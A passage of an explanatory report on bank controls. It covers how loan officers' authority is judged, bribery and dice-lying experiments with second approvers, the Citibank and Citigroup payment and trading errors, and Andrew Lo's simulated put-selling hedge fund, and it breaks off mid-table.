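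| Defaults by the end of year 3 | 14 | 11 |
| Defaults as a share of all loans made | 4.7% | 3.1% |

The growing officer's record looks a third better only because more of her loans are new. A bank that uses this measure to decide whose limits to raise will favour the officers whose lending has grown fastest. It can avoid this by comparing loans of the same age.

The economy also distorts an officer's record. At the Chinese bank, an officer whose borrowers repaid 80% of their loans on time would have looked outstanding before the reform, when the average was 54%, but below average afterwards, when it was 87%. Comparing her with colleagues who lent in the same city and year removes most of this effect, but it doesn't show how her borrowers would do in a recession if none of them has been through one.

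One officer's loans also produce very few defaults. The US bank's 130 or so officers handled more than 30,000 applications in two years, or roughly 115 each per year. About 31% of applications became loans in 2004, which makes about 36 loans per officer per year. An average officer would have 1.5 bad loans from a year's lending at a default rate of 4.2%, and 1.9 at 5.2%. The bank could not have seen the harm from volume pay in any one officer's results, but it could detect it by comparing the dozens of officers on the scheme with a similar group.

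### How banks change personal limits

Lending authority usually belongs to a post, but many banks also set a personal limit for each officer and review it from time to time. Reviewers can consider the officer's training and experience, the losses on her loans, and whether auditors found that she followed the rules. The bank can cut or suspend her limit if she breaks them.

There is little public evidence on how well this works. The Italian bank set its limits by branch, so its experience can't show the effect of rewarding an individual. The Chinese bank promoted officers with good repayment records, but nobody has shown whether they made good decisions in their new posts. A researcher would need to follow officers for years after their limits went up or down, and compare them with similar officers whose limits stayed the same. Banks have little reason to publish such records, and a fair comparison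 is difficult because they raise the limits of people they already think well of.

A good record on small loans may also be a poor guide to larger ones. Agarwal and Ben-David built a model that predicted default reasonably well for loans within the usual range of sizes but failed for loans outside it. Similarly, an officer who has done well with loans of up to $300,000 may struggle to judge loans of $3m, where the borrowers have more complicated finances.

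The Argentine careers also suggest that an officer will report fewer troubled borrowers if the bank cuts her authority whenever she reports one. The bank would do better to cut her authority much more sharply when someone else finds the problem, and to treat an early warning as evidence that she can handle a higher limit.

### Authority, pay or accountability

Defaults rose at the US bank because it began paying loan officers by volume. The officers' powers did not change, and the same committees approved their loans. Ratings became more accurate in China and Argentina because officers were held accountable for them, which made the officers more careful or more candid. They gained no power to lend.

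The evidence supports a more modest claim about authority itself. Officers with more authority seem to work harder and make more use of what they know about a borrower, and in Italy they asked for less collateral. None of this shows that they made safer loans. An officer who can act on her own judgement will use what she knows, but her optimism and her interest in a bonus will also affect her decisions.

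A bank deciding whether to raise a loan officer's limit can judge her better by the accuracy of her risk ratings than by her default rate alone. If she rated a loan as risky and charged accordingly, she may have judged it well even if it failed. Giving every borrower top ratings during a boom is little evidence of good judgment. The bank can also check her ratings before any loan defaults by having a colleague take over some of her files and rate the same borrowers again.

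## Experiments on whether a second decision-maker reduces bribery and lying

A colleague whom a bank asks to approve a loan officer's loans, or to rate her borrowers again, may not object when something is wrong, especially if both of them gain from going ahead. Researchers can rarely observe such collusion in a real bank because the people involved hide it, so several have studied it in laboratory games.

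In one experiment, two people who had to agree granted corrupt favours almost twice as often as one person deciding alone, but in others, a second person reduced bribery. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the two can talk to each other and whether they share the gain.

### The bribery game

*An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) introduced a game that later researchers adapted. One player represents a firm that wants a favour, such as a permit to pollute, and the other represents the public official who can grant it. The instructions call them player 1 and player 2 and never mention bribes.

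In each round the firm may offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency. The firm pays a fee of 2 talers to make an offer, even if the official refuses. If he accepts, he receives three times the amount offered, because the same sum means more to an official than to a large firm. He then decides whether to grant the favour, which earns the firm 20 talers but costs the official 6 and each of the 16 other participants in the room 3.

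Suppose that the firm offers 6 talers:

| What happens | Firm ends with | Official ends with | The 16 others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer, no favour | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Official refuses the offer, no favour | 34 | 36 | 0 |
| Official accepts but grants no favour | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Official accepts and grants the favour | 48 | 48 | –48 |

A successful bribe leaves the firm and the official each 12 talers better off, while everyone else loses 48. But the official would gain even more by keeping the money and granting nothing. The firm can't take him to court, so it has to trust him.

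The same pair plays 30 rounds, which gives them time to build that trust. Officials granted the favour in 65% of rounds, although in theory selfish players would never bribe. A selfish official has no reason to grant a favour in the last round, so the firm has no reason to pay for one, and the same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Officials granted the favour just as often in a version where it harmed nobody, so the harm to the other participants apparently made no difference.

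A small risk of punishment did. In a third version, each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance of detection, which cost both players all their earnings and excluded them from the remaining rounds. The chance of detection for a pair that bribed in every round was:

1 – 0.997³⁰ = 8.6%

When there was a small risk of detection, the average offer fell by about 35%, and officials granted the favour in only 44% of rounds. Most participants underestimated how quickly such small risks add up, so the threat probably seemed smaller to them than it was, but it still reduced bribery. Each version of the experiment had only 18 pairs, but the effect was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

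### Two officials in place of one

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested what happens when two officials must agree. His 192 participants at the University of Munich each played ten rounds with the same partners. The briber started each round with 12 units and could offer up to all of them. As in the original game, the official received three times the offer if he accepted it. The favour was worth 16 units to the briber and cost outsiders 24. It also cost the official 4 units, in place of a real chance of detection.

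With one official and an offer of 5 units, a successful bribe leaves both sides with the same amount:

briber: 12 – 5 + 16 = 23

official: 12 + 15 – 4 = 23

If the briber offers nothing and the official grants nothing, each keeps 12.

When two officials decided together, each first made a private choice. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute before making a final choice. The favour required both officials' approval.

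| Who decided | Groups | Average offer | Deals that ended in a favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, facing one briber | 24 | 3.18 | 25% |
| Two officials separately, facing two bribers | 12 | 3.16 | 25% |
| Two officials jointly, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 16 | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two officials jointly, splitting each tripled bribe | 12 | 4.15 | 42% |

If each member of a pair had agreed to the favour as often as a lone official did, both would have agreed in at most 25% of cases, or about 6% (25% × 25%) if their votes had been unrelated. The actual rates were 42% and 47%.

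Splitting the bribe between two officials halved what each received from a given offer, but the rate of favours fell only from 47% to 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Bribers offered more, apparently because they expected some resistance.

Pairs were also more selective than lone officials. Schikora estimated that an offer of 2 units succeeded 15% of the time with a lone official and 9% with a pair who each received the full bribe. For an offer of 8 units, the figures were 56% and 72%. By refusing small bribes and rewarding large ones, the pairs taught the briber to pay more. Someone reviewing a pair's record might mistake its refusals for honesty.

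The messages support this reading. Of the 28 pairs, 22 exchanged messages, which Schikora divided into 132 statements. More than half contained an argument about how to make the most money from the briber over the remaining rounds. Eleven were recommendations to turn down an offer so that the next one would be higher. Only about 12% mentioned the harm to outsiders, and some of those also included an argument for profit. When someone raised the harm, an argument for cooperating with the briber followed in more than three-quarters of cases, and 82% of those conversations ended in a favour. These last two percentages are rough because they come from a handful of conversations.

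Officials who objected to the favour often gave way. In 144 of 400 possible deals, one official in the pair at first wanted to grant the favour and the other did not. The objector could have stopped the deal by keeping to his original choice, but 86 of these deals (60%) still went through.

Schikora concludes that pairs are better than individuals at working out which strategy pays, and that the official with the more profitable argument persuades the other. The messages fit this explanation. But an official may also have given in because blocking a bribe would take money away from his partner, whom he had to face again in the next round. The messages are less likely to show this motive, because people seldom write it down.

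### Whether the two can talk

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany. It also found that groups were more corrupt, in both countries and whether they were paying or receiving the bribe. The data, available in *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), cover 504 students at universities in Kassel and Nankai.

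Only German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. In Germany, all-male groups were the most corrupt and all-female groups the most honest. In China, mixed groups were more corrupt than groups of one sex. Because the patterns differed so much between the two countries, the study gives a bank little basis for choosing its approvers by sex.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch got a different result when they required two potential bribers to agree before the official received any money. This made no difference when people played a single round, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Having the second person on the briber's side probably doesn't explain the contrast with the other experiments, since groups of bribers in China and Germany were also more corrupt than individuals.

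*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student's seminar paper at the University of Passau, gives a more likely explanation. Horten noticed that group members could talk to each other in the experiments where groups took more bribes, while the two bribers in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's game could not. If two people can't talk, each has to guess whether the other will go along, and neither can persuade the other to drop an objection.

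Horten tested this with 177 people. A firm could offer two officials a bribe, and both had to accept it for the deal to go through. Some pairs decided without any contact, and others could chat for 30 seconds first.

| Outcome of an offer | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Each official's own rate of acceptance | 50% | 52% |
| Both accept | 25% | 41% |
| Both refuse | 25% | 38% |
| One accepts and one refuses | 50% | 21% |

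Without a chat, the officials appeared to decide independently, since two people who each accept 50% of the time would both accept in 25% of cases. The chat hardly changed how many officials accepted. It mainly made the two officials more likely to reach the same decision, so more bribes succeeded and more were refused by both. A control that depends on one of two people objecting loses much of its value when they stop disagreeing, even if neither becomes less honest.

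This evidence is weak because participants received snacks instead of cash, and the only harm to society was that the experimenter tore up a blank sheet of paper for each successful bribe. Firms also offered fewer bribes when officials could chat. Unlike Schikora's officials, these officials got new partners every round, so they had no relationship to protect. That may be why talking made it more common for both officials to refuse here, whereas in Munich it mostly helped the official who wanted the money.

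### Whether the briber knows whom to pay

Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring a second approval significantly reduced corruption. They attribute this to the briber's greater uncertainty about how to satisfy two people instead of one.

For example, suppose that each official's lowest acceptable bribe is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. An offer of 6 has a 60% chance of satisfying one official. If the briber has to bribe two officials and offers each of them 6, the chance that both will be satisfied is only 36%. To get back above 60%, he would have to offer each of them 8, which would give him a 64% chance.

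Fan and colleagues then added an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept, and the benefit of the second approval disappeared. For example, if the intermediary knows that one official wants 3 and the other wants 7, the briber can pay exactly those amounts and be sure of success.

A bank employee who knows which approver asks the fewest questions has much the same information, and can wait until that approver is on duty instead of bribing anyone. The Argentine bank's fixed approval levels were a partial defence against this. A stricter bank could also have its system pick the approver at random from those with enough authority. Random selection won't help if all the likely approvers sit together and have the same habits.

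### Lying in pairs

An approver who takes no bribe can still help a colleague by approving a record he knows is false. Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied something close to this with dice in *The collaborative roots of corruption*.

Two players sat at separate computers. The first rolled a die in private and typed in the result. The second saw that number, then rolled another die in private and typed in the result. If the two numbers matched, each player received that number in euros, so two sixes paid €6 to each. Otherwise, neither got anything. Each pair repeated this 20 times, and nobody could check the dice.

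Honest players would report a match in 16.7% of rounds. The 20 pairs reported a match in 81.5% of rounds, while people who rolled both dice themselves reported a match in 55%, so pairs lied more than individuals.

These figures also give an idea of how often the second player lied. If he always reports a true match, and misreports a share *s* of the rolls that don't match, then:

reported matches = 1/6 + 5/6 × *s*

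For the pairs, this makes *s* about 78%. Weisel and Shalvi also changed what the second player earned while the first player's pay stayed the same:

| Second player's pay | Matches reported | Estimated share of other rolls misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the match | 81.5% | 78% |
| €6 for any match | 76.5% | 72% |
| €1 for any match | 61% | 53% |
| €1 whether or not the numbers match | 41.5% | 30% |

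In the last row, the second player's position is closest to that of a bank's second approver, who should earn the same whatever he decides. Lying fell by more than half, but the second player still misreported almost a third of the rolls that didn't match. He earned nothing by doing so, so he was apparently willing to lie for the other player's benefit.

Changing the first player's pay in the same ways had nearly the same effect, even though only the second player could complete a match. When the first player's pay was fixed, the second player lied less often, although he could still earn up to €6 by lying. People seem to lie more readily when they can tell themselves that someone else gains too. In a bank, a trader's bonus could therefore affect an approver's honesty even if the approver has no bonus.

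Lying also seemed to spread within pairs. In five of the 20 pairs with shared pay, the first player reported a six every time, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the second players in the other 15 pairs did so. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that the second player took a run of sixes as an invitation to lie. The influence may have gone both ways, since a first player whose partner matches every number soon learns that he can safely report sixes.

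In a second experiment in the United Kingdom, pairs with shared pay again reported more matches than pairs in which the second player's pay was fixed. Doubling the stakes made no difference. Adding £2 to every payment, so that players earned something even without a match, may have reduced lying among pairs with shared pay, but that result could be due to chance.

Nobody could prove that any single roll was false, but the totals showed that many pairs had lied. An honest pair had less than a 1 in 300 chance of reporting nine or more matches in 20 rounds, yet half of the second players with shared pay reported a match in every round. A bank can catch this kind of collusion without a witness by checking for improbably good results, though this check would be less likely to catch a pair who lied in every fourth round.

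### What changes in a bank

In the bribery games, both officials shared the gain. A bank's second approver should have no share, but this is less common than one might expect. Suppose a trader asks her desk head to approve a position above her limit that is expected to earn $2m. If 10% of the desk's profit goes into a bonus pool and the desk head gets a quarter of the pool, his approval is worth $50,000 to him. If the position loses $20m instead, he may lose his bonus or his job, but the bank bears the loss. He is much like the dice players who shared the gain. A risk officer on a fixed salary is more like the player who got €1 regardless of the outcome.

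An approver can also have a stake in only one of the possible decisions. In *Bribery*, Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016) had two participants compete for a prize, and both could bribe the referee who picked the winner. When the referee could keep only the winner's bribe, the bribes distorted her judgement. A manager who receives a bonus only when a deal closes has a similar incentive.

Banks have stronger deterrents than most of these games. An approver who colludes can lose his career or go to prison, while the officials in Schikora's experiment could not be caught. If a 0.3% chance of losing an afternoon's earnings reduced corrupt favours by a third, a serious threat of dismissal should do at least as much. But the gains from collusion in a bank are much larger than the average of about €14 that Schikora's participants earned, and colleagues may have known each other for years,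 rather than for ten rounds of a game.

A bank approver can also do harm without lying. According to Conventus Law (2020), a legal publication, an approval implies that the approver has reviewed the terms of a transaction and its supporting documents, and approvers should question anything unusual. An approver who would rather not find a problem can skip the documents, whereas a dishonest dice player has to enter a number he knows is wrong. Afterwards, it will be hard to tell whether the approver was helping a colleague or was only busy. None of the games let players skip a review in this way, so they may understate how easily a second approver becomes useless. They also don't test whether he would catch an honest mistake, because the players had no documents to examine.

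In his dissertation, *Four Essays on Corruption and Cooperation*, Schikora (2010) cites several studies as evidence that results from corruption experiments hold outside the laboratory. This gives some reason to take the experimental games seriously as a guide to bribery, but less reason to apply them to banks, where the approver is often senior to the person asking or, as at MF Global, depends on that person.

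Records of real fraud can't easily show whether a second decision-maker reduces it. If frauds by several people cause larger losses than frauds by one, the reason may be collusion, or it may be that large schemes need more people to forge the invoice, approve it and release the payment. The records also omit frauds that people abandoned because they would have needed a second signature. A fair test would require similar branches with and without a second approver, and few banks would agree to remove one for research.

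### When the second person is a check

The order in which people talk and decide can affect how corrupt their decisions are, and a bank can control that order. In Schikora's experiment, both officials chose the favour in their first private vote in 24% of cases when each received the full bribe and in 22% when they split it. If those votes had been final, pairs would have been about as corrupt as a lone official. The whole increase in corruption over a lone official came from deals in which one official changed his mind after the first vote.

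Even if the first vote had been binding, the second official would have made almost no difference. Officials in pairs cast about 40% of their individual first votes for the favour, compared with 25% for officials deciding alone. Earlier rounds may have persuaded some of them. Others may have voted for the favour more easily because someone else could still stop it, which is also a risk whenever two people must sign.

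The German rule for riskier loans handles disagreement better than the game did, because if the votes are split, the loan is refused or goes to a higher level for a decision. In the game, the two officials settled the matter between themselves, and no one else learned that one had objected. Under the German rule, an objector only has to record his vote, although his colleague can still try to persuade him first.

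Banning conversations between approvers and loan officers altogether would be a mistake, since approvers at the Argentine bank seemed to make more use of a loan officer's judgement when they could question her in person. A bank can keep most of this benefit by having the approver read the documents and write down his view before he speaks to her. If he then changes a refusal to an approval, he should record what new fact persuaded him, and a third person should see the change. Learning that the borrower's factory closed for two months to install a machine would be a good reason to change the decision, but the officer's apparent confidence would not be enough.

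The experiments suggest that a second approver is most likely to act as an accomplice if he shares the profit, works with the same person for a long time and discusses each case before deciding. He is more likely to act as a check if his pay doesn't depend on the decision, the person seeking approval can't choose him, and he risks being found out. The evidence for fixed pay and for detection comes from direct comparisons within one experiment. The evidence for limiting discussion comes more from comparing different experiments, and none of these studies tested what happens when the approver writes down his view first.

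Counting an approver's refusals won't help a bank much in deciding whom to trust with approval power, since the pairs in Schikora's experiment refused small bribes partly to get larger ones. The bank would learn more by having someone unconnected to either decision-maker recheck a random sample of the deals they approved, using documents obtained directly from the customer or the counterparty.

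## Citibank, 2020: three approvers and a payment sent by mistake

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8m of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also wired them about $894m of its own money, the whole outstanding principal of the loan, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2022). Three people had approved the payment, as the bank's procedure required. None of them had any reason to collude, but all three held the same false belief about how the payment software worked.

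Banking Dive reported that some asset managers returned about $385m, but ten refused. In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that the ten could keep the rest. An appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022, and Citibank recovered most of the money.

### What the three approvers saw

Revlon was restructuring a $1.8 billion loan, and Citibank was the agent that passed its payments to the lenders. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains how a small interest payment put the principal at risk. Citibank's software, Flexcube, could handle the restructuring only if staff entered it as a full repayment. They then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that kept the money in the bank.

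According to Judge Furman's decision, a contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor there checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval.

The Flexcube screen listed the parts of the payment, with a space beside each for an internal account number. To keep the principal in the bank, the user had to enter the wash account in three places, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The first contractor entered it only beside PRINCIPAL. The bank's manual listed all three, but the two contractors and the manager believed PRINCIPAL was enough.

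The approvers had little reason to doubt what they saw on the screen. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, points out that the user had clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account. The second contractor therefore saw the entry he would have made himself. The manager also looked at it and replied that the principal was "going to wash".

Before the payment went out, Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without giving the amount, and asked whether to continue. The team expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning did not seem unusual, and the payment went ahead. When the bank discovered the error the next day, the manager at first reported a software fault, which suggests he was sure the entry had been right.

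All three people checked the entry against the rule as they understood it, but none of them compared the total the bank was about to send with the $7.8m it should have sent.

### Why more approvers may add little

If one reviewer misses 10% of errors, three reviewers who work independently should together miss only 0.1%:

10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

Now suppose that 2% of errors are invisible to all of them, because they learned the same wrong rule or look at the same misleading screen. Each reviewer still misses 10% of errors overall. That means each misses all of the shared 2%, plus another 8 percentage points from the remaining 98%. The share that *n* reviewers all miss is then:

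2% + 98% × (8/98)ⁿ

| Reviewers | Errors missed if all misses are independent | Errors missed if 2% are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

With three reviewers, about 20 times as many errors get through as the bank expects. Adding more reviewers makes almost no difference. To discover this, the bank has to check whether reviewers miss the same errors, because testing them individually would show the same 10% miss rate in both columns.

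A less accurate reviewer who tends to miss different errors can be more useful than another good one. Suppose the bank already has two of these reviewers, who together miss 2.7% of errors. Adding a third of the same kind lowers that share to 2.1%. Adding someone who misses half of all errors, but independently of the first two, lowers it to 1.3%.

The 2% is only an illustration. The share is probably much higher for unusual transactions, since people who rarely use a procedure tend to learn it from one another.

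### People check less when someone else is checking

Adding an approver can also make the others less careful. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, psychologists at Technische Universität Berlin, tested this in a simulated control room of a chemical plant (*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 2016). They gave 36 people, nearly all students, three tasks at once. The participants ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic under time pressure, changed the coolant in two vessels, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed problems in reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings.

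Participants believed the system was reliable but could make mistakes. It made none in the 144 diagnoses of the session, which lasted about 48 minutes. Some participants worked alone. Others learned that a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same system, and that only their joint result would count. Partners could not talk or see each other's screens.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
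|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Both partners together | 125 | 87% |

Two partners who each checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, would have covered about 137 diagnoses. The actual pairs covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. The experiment had so few pairs that it could easily have missed a modest gain, so it is better evidence that people make less effort with a partner than that the partner adds nothing.

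The gap also widened during the session, as people with a partner checked slightly less and people working alone checked slightly more. Both groups reported similar motivation afterwards, so the people with partners may not have noticed that they were doing less.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* included no failures, so it could not test whether people caught them. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this in two further experiments. People who had a partner and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person.

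It may seem odd that a 25% drop can cancel the benefit of a second person, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that someone working alone finds 90% of failures. A quarter less is 67.5%, and two people who each find 67.5% independently will together find:

1 – 0.325² = 89%

Another group in the same experiments had partners but expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than individuals did. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss of effort.

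In these experiments the partners worked at the same time, whereas a bank's second approver usually knows that the first has already finished. A later experiment by Cymek and colleagues is closer to the bank's situation. Its 42 participants looked for defects, some of them after a robot had inspected the same items. The British Psychological Society reports that people working with the robot looked less attentively, even though they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. The researchers suggest that these participants looked at the items without consciously processing what they saw. If so, an approver may miss what is in the documents even when the bank's log shows that he opened them all.

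A bank can recheck a sample of each approver's decisions and tell that person what they missed. This should help with carelessness, but it would probably not have prevented the Revlon payment, because looking longer at the same screen would only have confirmed that the wash account was in the PRINCIPAL field.

### A $444 billion order and 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58m of European shares, but typed 58 million into the order screen's field for units of a share index instead of the field for a dollar value. At about $7,684 a unit, this created an order for $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Shibu (2025), in *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, attributes the error to an extra zero, but that would have produced an order for only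 $580m.

The trader did check the size of the order, in a field that normally displays its value. But the price feed for that field was down, so the system used a price of –1:

58,000,000 × –1 = –58,000,000

The trader expected to see this number. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulator responsible for banks' soundness, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The rest were soft, and the trader overrode them all at once without scrolling down. Only one soft warning concerned the size of the whole order. That warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because the price was missing. A second window then displayed the total value of the remaining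 order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Control | Value of orders it stopped |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single shares | $248bn |
| Soft warnings and the final confirmation | None |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | $7bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163bn |
| Two monitoring teams | None |
| The trader, after looking at a separate risk system | $24.6bn |

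One monitoring team, which was covering for colleagues on leave, failed to act on 284 alerts about large orders. As European shares fell, it called other trading desks to find out why. The other team's system had filtered out most of the alerts, and its email about the problem came 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader found the error by chance while checking that a junior colleague had recorded a client's trade. The risk system showed a fast-growing $800m position that would gain if shares fell, when it should have shown one that would gain if they rose. The trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it, by which time the firm had sold $1.4bn of shares. The firm lost $48m, and the two regulators later fined it about £62m.

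A hard block on total order value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a cap of $4 billion in 2022, but London had none. London's hard block for each individual share was set at $2 billion, about 34 times the entire order the trader meant to place. Within two weeks, the firm added the missing block and cut the limit for individual shares to $250 million.

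Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. At 5%, the control would have stopped more of the sales. The Prudential Regulation Authority found a more basic weakness in another part of the business, where traders could change the maximum size in a trading system themselves and did so 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

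### An $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, explains that a sanctions check had held up four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee had to delete but didn't.

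A second employee checked the entry and also missed the error. The bank posted the $81 trillion credit at the start of the next business day, and 90 minutes later a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. This employee saw the entry's effect on the bank's books rather than the entry itself, and the amount was so large that even a careless reader of the balances had a fair chance of noticing it.

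No money left the bank, and Citigroup said its controls would have stopped any from leaving. This is easy to believe for a sum about 550 times the bank's market value, but less reassuring about smaller errors, since the $894m did leave in 2020. According to The Irish Times, Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no public figures for comparison, but several former regulators and risk managers considered near misses this large unusual.

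### Different information, a different method and a hard block

All three errors happened in unusual circumstances. Staff could process Revlon's restructuring in Flexcube only as a repayment that was not supposed to happen. The London trader was working on a bank holiday, when a price feed and one of the tools for building orders were unavailable. The employee in 2024 had to use a screen the bank rarely used. An approver's good record on ordinary payments is therefore weak evidence of how he will do on an unusual one, because he may never have needed to know the rule that matters. A bank could require a different kind of check whenever staff use a workaround, even for a payment as small as $280.

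For the Revlon payment, someone who had never seen the Flexcube screen could have started that check by reading Revlon's instructions and writing down how much should leave the bank. The system could then have added up the outgoing wires and compared the total with that figure, instead of someone reviewing the account fields again. The mismatch between $7.8m and roughly $900m would have been obvious even to someone who misunderstood the fields as the three approvers did.

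The two figures must come from separate sources. The London trader also compared an intended amount with a displayed one, but the system had calculated the displayed amount from the mistaken entry.

The $894m was Citibank's own money, so a hard block on paying lenders more than the borrower had supplied would have stopped the wires even if nobody noticed the mismatch. The drawback is that a bank may sometimes have good reason to pay lenders before the borrower's money arrives. But if the people who approved a payment can also release it from the block, they will probably release a mistaken payment for the same reason they approved it. It would be safer to cancel the payment and have someone outside the team confirm the amount with the borrower before anyone enters it again.

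A cap on payment size can't catch every error. If Citibank had sent the right $7.8m to the wrong lenders, the payment would have passed any sensible cap. To catch that mistake, a checker would have to compare the account numbers with details the lenders had supplied earlier.

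## Good returns that hide rare large losses: Andrew Lo's imaginary hedge fund

A trader who risks a rare, very large loss may look unusually good for years before the loss happens. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, made up a hedge fund to show how. A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund whose manager can borrow, use derivatives and keep the strategy secret. Lo called his fund Capital Decimation Partners and calculated what it would have earned at real market prices from 1992 to 1999.

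### Selling insurance against a fall in shares

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001), the fund's only strategy is to sell put options every month on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. The buyer of a put option pays a premium for the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date. The seller keeps the premium but must pay the difference if the price is below the strike on that date.

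The fund's puts had strikes about 7% below the index and ran for up to three months. It started with $10m. In December 1991, with the index at 387, it sold 2,300 contracts with a strike of 360. Each contract covered 100 units of the index, at a premium of $4.625 per unit:

2,300 × 100 × $4.625 = $1.06m

The index stood at 411 when the options expired in March, so the fund kept all of this. If the index had ended at 340, the fund would have had to pay $4.6m.

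The exchange required margin against the puts, so the number the fund could sell depended on its capital. Its positions grew as its profits built up, much as a successful trader's limit does.

| 1992–1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | –18.3% | –8.9% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
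| Sharpe ratio, per year | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Value of $10m at the end | $272m | $37m |

The Sharpe ratio is a common measure of how well an investor is paid for taking risk. It divides the average return above a safe investment by the standard deviation of returns. If government bills paid about 0.4% a month, the fund's ratio was:

(3.7 – 0.4) ÷ 5.8 × √12 = 1.97

Multiplying the monthly ratio by the square root of 12 gives a yearly ratio close to Lo's 1.94. By this measure the fund did twice as well as the index. Someone who saw only the monthly returns would probably have thought its manager highly skilled, even though a computer could have followed his rule.

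### What the 1990s left out

The fund's only bad spell came in August and September 1998, when it lost 32% after Russia defaulted on its debt. The fund had grown so much by then that the loss was about $37m, nearly four times its starting capital. But October and November were its two best months and more than made up the loss. An investor reading the record in 1999 could easily have taken this as proof that the manager knew how to handle a crisis.

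The index had fallen by only about 14% over those two months. On 19 October 1987, a little over four years before the simulation begins, it fell by about 20% in a day. Lo's figures for the fund's positions make it possible to estimate what such a day would have done. In January 1992 the index was at 419, and the fund had sold 1,950 puts with a strike of 390 as well as the 2,300 at 360. A 20% fall would have taken the index to 335.1. Settling the puts at that level would have cost:

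1,950 × 100 × (390 – 335.1) = $10.7m

2,300 × 100 × (360 – 335.1) = $5.7m

The total is $16.4m, and the fund had $10.8m of capital. A fall of about 17% would have been enough to wipe it out.

Selling puts can be reasonable. Lo points out that catastrophe reinsurers take on tail risk as a business, but they know what they could lose and hold reserves against it. The strategy may also make money on average, since people who sell insurance often charge more than the risk costs them. But an investor would be paying the manager for skill, and might give him more money, when the income came from a risk that anyone could have taken by selling the same options.

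### How little three clean years prove

Suppose a trader gains $2m a month with a probability of 99% and loses $250m with a probability of 1%. His expected result is a loss:

0.99 × $2m – 0.01 × $250m = –$0.52m a month

His chance of going three years without a losing month is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%. If he does, his profits hardly vary over that time, so his Sharpe ratio looks extremely good.

The bank can ask which monthly probabilities of loss, *p*, it can rule out after 36 clean months. At 95% confidence, it can rule out any that would have made such a record less than 5% likely:

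(1 – *p*)³⁶ = 0.05, so *p* = 8%

So the bank can rule out only probabilities above about 8%. With a 5% chance of loss each month, the trader would lose $10.6m a month on average but still have a 16% chance of three clean years. Ruling out a probability of 1% takes 299 clean months, or almost 25 years. Even then the bank could not be confident that he makes money, because he breaks even at 0.79%. Ruling that out takes 376 clean months, which is longer than most trading careers.

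Measuring a rare risk with any precision takes even more data. Lo calculates that estimating a 5% yearly probability with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of results.

Now suppose the bank doubles the trader's limit after each clean year, and that he always uses all of it.

| Year | Size of position | Profit in a clean year | Cost of one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
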